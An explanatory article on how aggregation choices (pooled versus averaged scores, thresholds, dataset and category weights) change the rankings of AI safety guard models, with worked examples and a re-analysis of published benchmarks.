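# How aggregation choices decide which safety classifier appears best

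## How a leaderboard turns safe and unsafe labels into one score

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as safe or unsafe. The text may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, or a social media post. Other software acts on the label, for instance by blocking the message or sending it to a human moderator. Companies and research groups have released many of these classifiers, and leaderboards rank them, usually by a single score. Someone has to decide how to combine thousands of labels into that score, and a different decision can put a different classifier first.

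### Where classifiers sit, and who compares them

Social platforms use classifiers to moderate posts. The European Commission lists "the accuracy and rate of error" of automated moderation among the things platforms must disclose under the Digital Services Act. The first reports in a common format were due at the end of February 2026, as the Commission announced in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). "Accuracy" can mean several things. In DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute argues for precision and recall, which separate wrongful flags from missed harm. He notes that independent experts asked Facebook for the same measures in 2019.

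Chatbots created a second use for classifiers. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Llama Guard* that no moderation tool available at the time distinguished what a user asks from what an AI system replies. Their model, trained from Meta's Llama 2, handles both with only a change of wording in its instructions. Builders now put an input guard before the chat model, an output guard after it, or both. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, an input guard can stop an attack before the main model uses any computing power on it, while an output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.

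Many readers of such comparisons are developers with a product to ship. Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library of guard models, *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, lists test results beside each model so that developers can choose "on evidence, not descriptions". Vendors read the rankings too. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre created GuardBench, a leaderboard with 40 datasets. When it went live, IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announced that IBM held six of the top ten places. IBM's four best models scored 86% and 85%, and the best from Nvidia or Meta scored 82%. The announcement does not specify what these are percentages of.

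### Twenty items, from raw score to overall score

In this invented example, a tester has 20 items. Each item is a prompt with a label that people have already agreed on, and 8 are labeled unsafe and 12 safe. The items also fall into two groups, 12 everyday requests and 8 role-play prompts, which ask the chatbot to act as a character. Role-play is a common way to get around a chatbot's rules, but it is often innocent. The classifier gives each prompt a raw score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means it rates the prompt as more likely to be unsafe.

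| Group | Human label | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | unsafe (3) | 0.95, 0.81, 0.35 |
| Everyday | safe (9) | 0.62, 0.44, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Role-play | unsafe (5) | 0.97, 0.90, 0.88, 0.74, 0.58 |
| Role-play | safe (3) | 0.66, 0.40, 0.12 |

A raw score becomes a label only when someone sets a threshold, the score above which the output counts as "unsafe". *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free classifier, gives the example of a frame from a war film that scores 0.86 for violence, which the tool flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word, and Inan and colleagues take its raw score from that word's probability.

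With a threshold of 0.5, the invented classifier flags nine of the 20 prompts. Setting its labels against the human ones gives four counts, with "unsafe" as the positive class:

- 7 true positives: unsafe prompts that it flags.
- 1 false negative: the unsafe everyday prompt at 0.35, perhaps a politely worded request for help tracking an ex-partner's phone.
- 2 false positives: the safe prompts at 0.62 and 0.66. The first might ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix.
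- 10 true negatives: safe prompts that it lets through.

The usual metrics are all ratios of these counts. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 7 of 8, or 87.5%. The miss rate is the remainder, 12.5%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 2 of 12, or 16.7%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 7 of 9, or 77.8%. Accuracy is the share of all items that it labels correctly, 17 of 20, or 85%. Prevalence, which depends only on the test set, is the share of items that are unsafe, 8 of 20, or 40%.

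A classifier can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything, or high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, and real tools do come close to these extremes. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested several on real prompts to a public chatbot. OpenAI's moderation tool of the time had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. HateBERT, a model for abusive language on social media, had 6.3% and 77.3%. Evaluators therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

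F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the true positives, false positives and false negatives. A harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two ingredients, so both tools came out badly, at 20.6% and 11.6%. For the invented classifier F1 is 14 / (14 + 2 + 1) = 0.824.

The tester can also compute everything separately in each group.

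| | Everyday (12) | Role-play (8) | All 20 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FN / FP / TN | 2 / 1 / 1 / 8 | 5 / 0 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 1 / 2 / 10 |
| Prevalence | 25% | 62.5% | 40% |
| Recall | 66.7% | 100% | 87.5% |
| False alarm rate | 11.1% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 87.5% | 85% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.824 |

The tester averages the two group scores to get one overall score: (0.667 + 0.909) / 2 = 0.788. A leaderboard would list the classifier's score as 78.8.

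### Four choices on the way

The same 20 raw scores could have produced quite different entries, all of them arithmetically correct.

The tester averaged two group scores. A pooled score, which is F1 computed once on the counts of all 20 items, would have been 82.4. An evaluator has good reason to pool if they think the test set is a fair sample of the inputs the classifier will receive. Averaging makes more sense when one dataset is large only because it was easy to collect.

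The score also depends on how prompts are grouped and how much weight each group gets. If the tester had counted everyday prompts double, because most users send those, the score would have been (2 × 0.667 + 0.909) / 3 = 0.747. On the GuardBench leaderboard, Google's ShieldGemma 9B has 70.85 and Meta's much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B has 70.78. Recomputing ShieldGemma's score from its row shows that it is the plain mean of six group scores: (77.41 + 61.27 + 72.17 + 71.85 + 69.90 + 72.52) / 6 = 70.85. Llama Guard leads by 16 points in the second group, 77.29 to 61.27, but ShieldGemma offsets this with leads of three to five and a half points in four others. A slightly larger weight on the second group would put Llama Guard ahead. Careful evaluators can disagree about the weights because they have different users in mind. A children's app, for example, needs to guard against different harms than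 a coding assistant does.

Evaluators disagree about which metric to use because they weigh missed harm and false alarms differently. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guards, treats recall as the critical measure on the grounds that missed harm is worse than a false alarm. Artificial Analysis prefers F1, which also penalises false alarms. OpenAI uses neither as the headline metric for two of its classifiers. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a separate figure for each of 13 harm categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, and no overall score. Each figure is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. For gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies whatever written policy a developer supplies, *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports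 "multi-policy accuracy", on which the larger version gets 46.3%.

The last choice is the threshold. At 0.7 instead of 0.5, the invented classifier raises no false alarms, but it also misses the unsafe role-play prompt, which it scored at 0.58. The group scores become 0.800 and 0.889, and the overall score rises from 78.8 to 84.4 even though the classifier now misses two unsafe prompts instead of one. To keep their own bias out, Lin and colleagues used 0.7 for Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer, because its makers' website recommended that value. Another evaluator could fairly object that vendors set their defaults for different purposes, and could instead tune every classifier to the task.

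Under the rule Mozilla.ai sets for its library in *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they share the same dataset version, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing code. The library's software blocks any others from appearing in the same column. Most comparisons that a developer could assemble from vendors' announcements would probably fail this rule.

### The whole chain in a real comparison

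Artificial Analysis had fifteen models, several of them in more than one mode, label the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. It computed F1 for each dataset and averaged the three results with equal weight. The firm says it did this so that the larger ToxicChat set would not dominate. Below, the unsafe shares of the first and last datasets are recomputed from published counts (754 of 1,699 and 200 of 450), as is each dataset's share of the prompts (its size divided by 7,232).

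| Dataset | Prompts | Unsafe | Share of all prompts | Weight in the headline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 23% | one third |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | about 7% | 70% | one third |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 6% | one third |

The datasets test rather different things. WildGuardTest comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to write harmful and harmless prompts and to rework many of them into jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Three people judged each prompt, and the majority decided its label. Their agreement on harmfulness was only moderate (0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the errors the benchmark counts are on prompts that people disagree about.

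ToxicChat contains prompts that users typed into a demo of the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023, and nearly all of them are harmless. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that look dangerous ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. They built it to expose chatbots that refuse too much, and they warn that the unsafe prompts are not a comprehensive test of safety. But this ranking uses F1 on the unsafe class, so a model's XSTest result depends heavily on how many of those 200 prompts it flags.

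Artificial Analysis set no numerical threshold for the models that answer in words. It ran them at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, and converted each answer into "safe" or "unsafe". Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard work from a written policy, so the firm wrote a broad one for each and used it on all three datasets. A model's rank may therefore depend partly on how well its policy matches the labels. The firm scored prompts only and left the slot for a chatbot's reply empty, so the headline number measures these models as input guards and is of little use to a buyer who needs an output guard.

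Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard, one of the fifteen models, mostly on prompts from the same process that produced WildGuardTest. This gives WildGuard some advantage on a third of the headline score.

Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and four of the fifteen models are from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It publishes the wording of its prompts and policies, and anyone can download the three datasets, so an outsider could repeat most of the run. It also charts recall against the share of safe prompts that each model lets through. It tells buyers that no single guard is best, because a consumer chat service may prefer one that rarely blocks safe content, while a clinical tool may prefer one that misses as little unsafe content as possible, even if its average F1 is lower.

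## One published comparison of 14 guard models, ranked in different ways

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (April 2026), by Reetu Raj Harsh, Bhaskarjit Sarmah and Stefano Pasquali, compares 14 open models on 79,331 items from four datasets. It pools the items, which lets the largest dataset dominate, whereas Artificial Analysis averaged its three datasets to prevent this. The paper ranks the models by recall. Qwen Guard came first with 0.840, although it has only 4 billion parameters and two of its rivals have 12 and 20 billion. Nvidia's Nemotron Safety came second with 0.773 and WildGuard third with 0.738.

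The paper's appendices break the results down by dataset, by harm category and by the cutoff that divides safe labels from unsafe ones, so anyone can redo the ranking with other choices. The dataset and category averages below do not appear in the paper. They and the false alarm rates were calculated from its tables.

### Where the items come from

| Dataset | Items | Unsafe | Safe | Share of all unsafe items |
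|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 67,521 | 31,583 | 35,938 | 72.8% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 11,553 | 0 | 26.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 154 | 0 | 0.4% |
| HarmBench | 103 | 103 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Total | 79,331 | 43,393 | 35,938 | 100% |

Every safe item comes from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an unusual dataset for comparing guard models. It was built to test how easily language models produce toxic text. The researchers collected 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each sentence in half to get a prompt and a continuation. Because toxic text is fairly rare online, they drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity. The share of unsafe items therefore reflects their sampling, not the share in real traffic.

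The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which is run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents by hand and found 88% agreement with it. Harsh and colleagues used their own rule to turn the scores into labels. For each of seven kinds of toxicity, they averaged the scores of the two half-sentences, and they called the item unsafe if the highest of the seven averages was above 0.5. This rule can label a sentence safe when only one half is toxic, and Gehman and colleagues found that toxicity is usually in one half. If one half scores 0.90 and the other 0.05, the average is 0.475, so the item counts as safe and a guard model that flags it is marked as raising a false alarm.

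Harsh and colleagues explain that the other three datasets contain no safe items because they are adversarial by design. That explanation does not fit BeaverTails, in which crowdworkers labeled 43% of the question-answer pairs in the smaller release and 45% in the larger one as safe (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Harsh and colleagues must have filtered those pairs out. The labels also apply to the question and answer together, while Harsh and colleagues leave "response-level classification" to future work. If their models saw only the questions, some of the "unsafe" items may be harmless questions that received a bad answer.

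The two smallest datasets consist of requests that a chatbot should refuse. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) supplies 313 such prompts in six categories, and 154 of the prompts remain in this comparison after filtering.

### Three leaders on four metrics

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.840 | 0.688 | 0.756 | 0.704 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.773 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.734 |
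| WildGuard | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.707 |
| MD-Judge | 0.709 | 0.732 | 0.720 | 0.699 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.688 | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| DynaGuard | 0.666 | 0.772 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| DuoGuard | 0.636 | 0.761 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| EthicalEye | 0.603 | 0.670 | 0.635 | 0.621 |
| PoliteGuard | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.531 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.511 | 0.740 | 0.604 | 0.628 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.455 | 0.822 | 0.586 | 0.648 |
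| Llama Guard | 0.333 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.586 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.249 | 0.807 | 0.380 | 0.556 |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.158 | 0.654 | 0.254 | 0.494 |

For many products, Harsh and colleagues are probably right to treat missed harm as worse than false alarms. But a ranking by recall alone doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that flagged everything would rank first.

Qwen Guard goes some way in that direction. It catches 0.8397 × 43,393 = 36,437 unsafe items. Its precision of 0.6879 implies that it flagged 36,437 / 0.6879 = 52,969 items in total, so it wrongly flagged 16,532 safe items, or 46% of the 35,938 in the test. The same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 31% for Nemotron Safety and 12% for ShieldGemma. Compared with Nemotron, Qwen Guard catches about 2,900 more unsafe items and wrongly flags about 5,300 more safe ones.

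Anyone who minds that trade-off will prefer Nemotron, which leads on F1 by less than half a point and on accuracy by three points. Qwen Guard falls to fifth on accuracy and eleventh on precision, where ShieldGemma comes first. The three most precise models are all among the four with the lowest recall. They flag little, but they are usually right when they do.

These results don't show how often the models would wrongly block a chatbot's users, because every false alarm is a disagreement with Perspective API, under the averaging rule above, about a sentence from the web. Some of Qwen Guard's 16,532 false alarms are presumably sentences that many people would call toxic. Harsh and colleagues also tested PoliteGuard, an Intel classifier that sorts text by politeness, and counted "impolite" as unsafe. It beats Llama Guard on recall, 0.587 to 0.333, which suggests that the test is far from a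 guard model's usual job.

### Equal weight for each dataset

In the pooled ranking, RealToxicityPrompts has almost three quarters of the weight in a model's recall, and StrongREJECT has less than half a percent. Averaging recall equally across the four datasets ranks the models in a different order. The table shows recall for the six models with the highest averages.

| Model | RealToxicityPrompts | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | BeaverTails | Sum / 4 | Pooled |
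|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety | 0.7303 | 0.9903 | 1.0000 | 0.8828 | 0.901 | 0.773 |
| WildGuard | 0.6656 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9313 | 0.899 | 0.738 |
| MD-Judge | 0.6215 | 0.9903 | 1.0000 | 0.9424 | 0.889 | 0.709 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.6243 | 0.9903 | 1.0000 | 0.8559 | 0.868 | 0.688 |
| DynaGuard | 0.5942 | 0.9806 | 1.0000 | 0.8532 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Qwen Guard | 0.8011 | 1.0000 | 0.5455 | 0.9477 | 0.824 | 0.840 |

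Qwen Guard drops to sixth of 14, behind the rest of the original top five and DynaGuard. It has the best recall of any model on both large datasets and a perfect score on HarmBench. The drop is due entirely to StrongREJECT, where it catches 84 of 154 prompts and the other five models in the table catch all of them.

Qwen Guard would need a StrongREJECT recall of about 0.855 to lead the averaged ranking, which means flagging 132 of the 154 prompts, 48 more than it did. In the pooled ranking, those 48 prompts would add about a tenth of a percentage point (48 / 43,393). The averaged ranking weights each dataset equally, so one StrongREJECT prompt counts as much as 205 unsafe sentences from RealToxicityPrompts (31,583 / 154).

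It is hard to say which ranking is fairer. Equal weighting lets a small set of 154 prompts strongly affect the ranking, and Qwen Guard's result on them is odd for a model that catches everything in HarmBench. That result needs a rerun before much is read into it. In its favor, equal weighting gives more influence to requests for help with something harmful, which are closer to what most chatbot guards have to catch than half a toxic sentence from a web page. Nemotron's lead over WildGuard in the averaged column is too small to matter. It is 0.0016, and a single HarmBench prompt moves the average by 0.0024 (1 / 103 / 4).

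Harsh and colleagues looked at the datasets separately to check that no one source was driving the ranking. They concluded that the order is consistent across sources, with Qwen Guard ahead on the two large datasets and the bottom models poor everywhere. Qwen Guard does lead on the two large datasets, but it ranks eleventh on StrongREJECT, behind gpt-oss-safeguard, which catches 128 of the 154 prompts there despite ranking thirteenth overall. EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks third on RealToxicityPrompts and thirteenth on BeaverTails.

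Part of the paper's discussion treats the three smaller datasets as one "adversarial" block. Pooling them would hide the StrongREJECT result, because BeaverTails supplies 11,553 of the 11,810 items (98%). Qwen Guard's recall on the block is (10,949 + 84 + 103) / 11,810 = 0.943, and MD-Judge's is (10,888 + 154 + 102) / 11,810 = 0.944, a lead of about eight items for MD-Judge.

### Equal weight for each harm category

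The benchmark also divides its items into eight kinds of harm, which differ in size as much as the datasets do. Harassment has 23,345 items, while suicide and self-harm has 173. The printed category counts add up to 78,380, far more than the 43,393 unsafe items, so they probably include safe items and cannot be used to weight the miss rates. An equal-weight average can still be computed from the miss rates in each category.

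At the top, nothing happens. The seven models with the highest pooled recall keep exactly the same order, from Qwen Guard at 0.855 to DuoGuard at 0.681. Qwen Guard's eight miss rates, for instance, run from 1.9% for violence to 27.4% for threats and add up to 116.3, so its average is 116.3 / 8 = 14.5%. The next three models turn round completely:

| Miss rate, % | EthicalEye | PoliteGuard | GuardReasoner |
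|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 81.4 | 59.9 | 9.7 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 58.4 | 46.8 | 6.4 |
| Hate speech | 51.7 | 30.4 | 30.2 |
| Sexual content | 22.5 | 59.7 | 40.6 |
| Health misinformation | 78.5 | 65.7 | 20.1 |
| Harassment | 10.5 | 16.0 | 57.6 |
| Profanity | 7.7 | 17.4 | 67.3 |
| Threats | 55.8 | 55.8 | 39.0 |
| Sum / 8 | 45.8 | 44.0 | 33.9 |
| Averaged recall | 0.542 | 0.560 | 0.661 |
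| Pooled recall | 0.603 | 0.587 | 0.511 |

EthicalEye has the lowest miss rate of all 14 models on both harassment and profanity. Harassment is the largest category, so this helps its pooled score a lot. But it misses four fifths of the violent content, which the pooled score largely hides. GuardReasoner has the opposite profile. A parent choosing a filter for a teenager's chatbot would surely prefer the model that misses 6% of suicide and self-harm content to the one that misses 58%, whatever their pooled ranking.

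GuardReasoner's figures need some caution. Its overall miss rate of 39.0% in the category results implies a recall of 0.610, but its published recall is 0.511. Its HarmBench recall of 0.9898 matches 97 out of 98 prompts but no whole number out of 103, so the test may have dropped some of its answers. Subtracting the full 9.9-point gap from its average would leave it at 0.562, level with PoliteGuard and still above EthicalEye.

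### Moving the cutoff behind the labels

The cutoff of 0.5 on the Perspective scores is a different thing from a classifier's own threshold. It decides which items are truly unsafe for the purposes of the test, so moving it changes the answer key and leaves every model's output as it was. Harsh and colleagues tried five cutoffs. These are the F1 scores of the five models with the highest pooled recall:

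| Cutoff | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all items | 90.6% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Qwen Guard | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.756 | 0.582 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.605 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.758 | 0.734 | 0.606 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.729 | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.553 |

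At 0.3, the order from best to worst is Qwen, Nemotron, WildGuard, MD-Judge, Granite, and at 0.7 it is exactly reversed. A model that flags freely is nearly always right when nine in ten items are unsafe. Qwen Guard's precision is 0.965 in that case, but it drops to 0.338 when only a quarter of items are unsafe.

Qwen Guard ranks first on recall at all five cutoffs, with recall between 0.712 and 0.923. Harsh and colleagues conclude from this analysis that "model rankings remain consistent across all thresholds". That is true of first place on recall, but not of lower places or of F1. PoliteGuard, for example, is fourth on recall at 0.3, ninth at 0.5 and tenth at 0.7. They also write that F1 peaks at 0.5 for most models, which they take as a sign of "optimal balance". By their own figures, it peaks there for only three of the 14 (DynaGuard, GuardReasoner and ShieldGemma), and all five models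 in the table peak at 0.4. Even if the claim were true, it would be a poor reason to prefer a cutoff, because whether a sentence counts as toxic should not depend on which cutoff gives guard models the highest scores.

Gehman and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 because Perspective's scores were calibrated, which in their view made a score of 0.5 a 50% probability of toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. The score is therefore not the probability of toxicity on text with a different mix. They add that researchers tend to choose a cutoff for each study and often don't report it.

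Perspective's scores also change between versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with a newer version. With the cutoff still at 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public leaderboard, which produced 24 changes of rank on its main toxicity metric. A newer version of Perspective could therefore affect the guard comparison roughly as a higher cutoff does, even if nobody changes the cutoff. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API shuts down on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to check this.

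### Qwen Guard's third label

Most of the 14 models label content as safe or unsafe. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's rules apply. The Qwen Team reports scores in a strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe. Harsh and colleagues used the strict mode, reasoning that such content is harmful in some contexts.

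Under the loose reading, Qwen Guard falls from first to tenth on recall and rises to first on precision, even though its answers are the same under both readings. Tenth place puts its recall between GuardReasoner's 0.511 and ShieldGemma's 0.455, a drop of at least 33 points.

*RealGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival guard model, reports a smaller drop in recall for the same Qwen model on harmful requests. Recall falls from 94.6% in strict mode to 78.3% in loose mode, while F1 rises from 76.6 to 83.7. That loss of 16 points, compared with 33 or more here, suggests that Qwen Guard used "controversial" unusually often on this benchmark's unsafe items. Rude sentences cut from web pages seem likely to get that label, since how harmful they are depends a good deal on context.

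### Results that survive

Parts of the recall ranking stay the same under every change described above. MetaHateBERT, a hate speech classifier, is last on recall in the pooled ranking, in both averaged rankings and at every cutoff. Nemotron Safety is always first or second, though it ties with WildGuard for second at a cutoff of 0.7. The seven models with the highest pooled recall always rank above ShieldGemma, Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and MetaHateBERT, even when Qwen Guard is in loose mode. The order within that bottom group never changes.

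The sizes of the gaps are much less stable. Llama Guard's recall is 0.333 when pooled and 0.675 when averaged over datasets ((0.2198 + 0.9223 + 0.9286 + 0.6310) / 4). For gpt-oss-safeguard, recall is 0.249 when pooled and 0.551 when averaged. Both models catch more than 80% of HarmBench and StrongREJECT but only about a fifth of the unsafe sentences in RealToxicityPrompts. Harsh and colleagues warn that large models miss "up to 75% of unsafe content", but that figure mostly reflects results on RealToxicityPrompts.

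Both models score higher in other tests. *RealGuard* reports a recall of 63.6% on harmful requests for Llama Guard 4, the version tested here. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor that also compares guard models, reports F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard of 74.0 on ToxicChat, 75.4 on WildGuardTest, 78.5 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 79.3 on Aegis 2.0. F1 scores from datasets with different prevalence are not directly comparable, but each one implies a minimum recall. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 0.740 requires a recall of 0.740 / (2 − 0.740) = 0.587, more than twice what Harsh and colleagues measured. gpt-oss-safeguard also scores higher than Llama Guard 4 on all four datasets, the reverse of their order in the recall ranking.

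## Pooled scores and group-averaged scores

Qwen Guard ranked first of 14 guard models on pooled recall but sixth when every dataset counted equally. A pooled score is also an average of the group scores, but with unequal weights. For accuracy and recall, those weights depend only on the test set. For F1, they also depend on how many items each classifier flags, so one classifier can score higher than another in every group and still have a lower pooled score.

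### The formulas and their weights

For each group, let n be the number of items, u the number of unsafe items and f the number of items the classifier flags. G is the number of groups, and Σ means a sum over all groups.

| Metric | Score in one group | Group-averaged score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / n | Σ[(TP + TN) / n] / G | Σ(TP + TN) / Σn |
| Recall | TP / u | Σ[TP / u] / G | ΣTP / Σu |
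| F1 | 2TP / (u + f) | Σ[2TP / (u + f)] / G | 2ΣTP / Σ(u + f) |

The F1 row uses the usual formula but writes the denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, as u + f, where u = TP + FN is the number of unsafe items and f = TP + FP is the number of flagged items.

Multiplying a group's score by its denominator gives back the numerator. Every pooled score is therefore a weighted average of the group scores, with the denominators as weights:

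pooled score = Σ(weight × group score) / Σ(weight)

Each group's weight is n for accuracy, u for recall and u + f for F1. In the invented test of 20 prompts, the everyday group had 3 unsafe prompts and 3 flagged ones, so its F1 weight is 6. The role-play group had 5 unsafe prompts and 6 flagged ones, so its F1 weight is 11. Pooled F1 is (6 × 0.667 + 11 × 0.909) / 17 = 0.824, the same as before. The recall weights are 3 and 5, so pooled recall is (3 × 0.667 + 5 × 1.000) / 8 = 0.875.

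The values of n and u are the same for every classifier in a test, but f varies. A classifier that flags a lot in one group therefore gives that group more weight in its own pooled F1. The effect is stronger for pooled precision, which weights each group by f alone.

### Ahead in every group, behind overall

Suppose classifier A has higher accuracy than classifier B in every group. The difference between their pooled accuracies is Σ[n × (A's accuracy − B's accuracy)] / Σn, where n is the number of examples in each group. Every term in the sum is positive, so A's pooled accuracy is also higher. The same proof works for recall, with n replaced by u, the number of unsafe examples in each group. It fails for F1 because A and B have different group weights, so the difference between their pooled scores is no longer a weighted sum of the group differences.

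The following invented example shows how far apart the results can be.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (10 unsafe items): TP / FN / FP | 10 / 0 / 80 | 1 / 9 / 0 |
| Group 1: F1 | 20 / 100 = 0.20 | 2 / 11 = 0.18 |
| Group 2 (100 unsafe items): TP / FN / FP | 92 / 8 / 8 | 91 / 9 / 9 |
| Group 2: F1 | 184 / 200 = 0.92 | 182 / 200 = 0.91 |
| Group-averaged F1 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Pooled F1 | 204 / 300 = 0.68 | 184 / 211 = 0.87 |

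A scores higher than B in both groups but 19 points lower when the groups are pooled. Both classifiers do badly in group 1. A's 80 false alarms there raise the group's weight in A's pooled score to 100 / 300, or 33%. B flags only one item in group 1, so the group's weight in B's pooled score is only 11 / 211, or 5%.

The pooled ranking seems more sensible here, because A makes 96 errors in total and B makes 27. The two have similar F1 scores in group 1, even though A raises eight false alarms for every unsafe item it catches and B misses nine of the ten unsafe items. But B's pooled F1 of 0.87 doesn't show how poorly it detects unsafe items in that group. If the classifier were being installed for group 1, A might be the better choice.

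Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials* (2019) gives an example with two students. Fred has a higher average than Jane in both year 1 (50 to 40) and year 2 (70 to 62), but Jane has the higher overall average, 57.6 to 56.0. This is because both students had better marks in year 2, when Jane took eight of her ten modules and Fred took only three of his ten.

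The students' averages reverse because Fred and Jane have different weights. Classifiers in the same test receive the same items, so their accuracy and recall can't reverse this way unless answers are missing, as some of GuardReasoner's may be on HarmBench. Pooled and averaged recall can still rank two classifiers differently, as they did with Qwen Guard, but only if each classifier is ahead in at least one group. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) suggests that the gap between averaged and aggregate performance may be the crux of Simpson's paradox. It adds that the gap also matters in training, where a model with a better average score per sample can score worse on the whole dataset.

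### What "macro F1" can mean

Papers often call pooled scores "micro" and group-averaged scores "macro". The names don't specify what the groups are. "Macro F1" can be a mean over the safe and unsafe classes, over harm categories or over datasets. The 20 prompts give a different number for each choice that they allow:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled F1 on the unsafe class | 14 / 17 | 0.824 |
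| Micro F1 over the safe and unsafe classes | 34 / 40 | 0.850 |
| Macro F1 over the safe and unsafe classes | (0.824 + 0.870) / 2 | 0.847 |
| Macro F1 over everyday and role-play prompts | (0.667 + 0.909) / 2 | 0.788 |

The 0.870 (20 / 23) is F1 with "safe" as the positive class. Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy, because every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that this holds for any number of classes when each item has exactly one label. A reported micro F1 of 85% may therefore just be accuracy.

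F1 for each harm category is awkward to define because a false alarm on a harmless prompt doesn't belong to any category. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, avoid the problem by making models name the harm and computing category F1 on the unsafe texts only. Their benchmark, GuardZoo, has 32,460 texts from nine earlier datasets and covers 15 harm categories. They publish both the macro score and the micro score, which pools the category labels.

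The two scores usually rank models in the same order. They agree on 34 of the 36 possible pairs, counted from Mo and colleagues' results for nine models tested without further training. In one of the two exceptions, ShieldGemma 9B beats ShieldGemma 2B on the macro score, 40.79 to 39.89, but narrowly loses on the micro score, 48.38 to 48.51. The gaps are larger in the other, where ShieldGemma 27B beats Qwen3Guard 0.6B on the macro score, 16.72 to 10.31, but loses on the micro score, 20.42 to 23.40.

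The disagreement is larger on texts from two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training. After further training on the other seven datasets, ShieldGemma 9B scores 6.5 points higher on micro (44.25 to 37.79) than a system that sends each text to specialist classifiers, but 1.7 points lower on macro (24.52 to 26.23).

Macro category F1 is a poor guide to whether a model would block harmful content. Llama Guard 3 8B has an F1 of 69.9 for separating unsafe texts from safe ones, but a macro category F1 of 3.9. Training it on GuardZoo's own categories raises the macro score to 68.8, so much of the original gap was probably a mismatch between the model's list of harms and GuardZoo's.

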